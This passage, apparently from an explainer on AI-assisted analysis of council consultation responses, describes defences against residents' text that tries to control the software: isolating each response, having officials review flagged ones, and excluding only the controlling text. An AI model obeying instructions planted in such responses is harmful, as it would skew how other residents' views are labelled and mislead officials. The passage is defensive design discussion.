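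For most consultations, the council can combine these methods by processing every response in isolation, having officials read the flagged ones, and excluding only the text that tries to control the software. Officials would have to judge unclear cases. For example, if the resident wrote that anyone who asks for delivery bays accepts the closure in principle, an official could record this as the resident's argument and leave everyone else's label unchanged.
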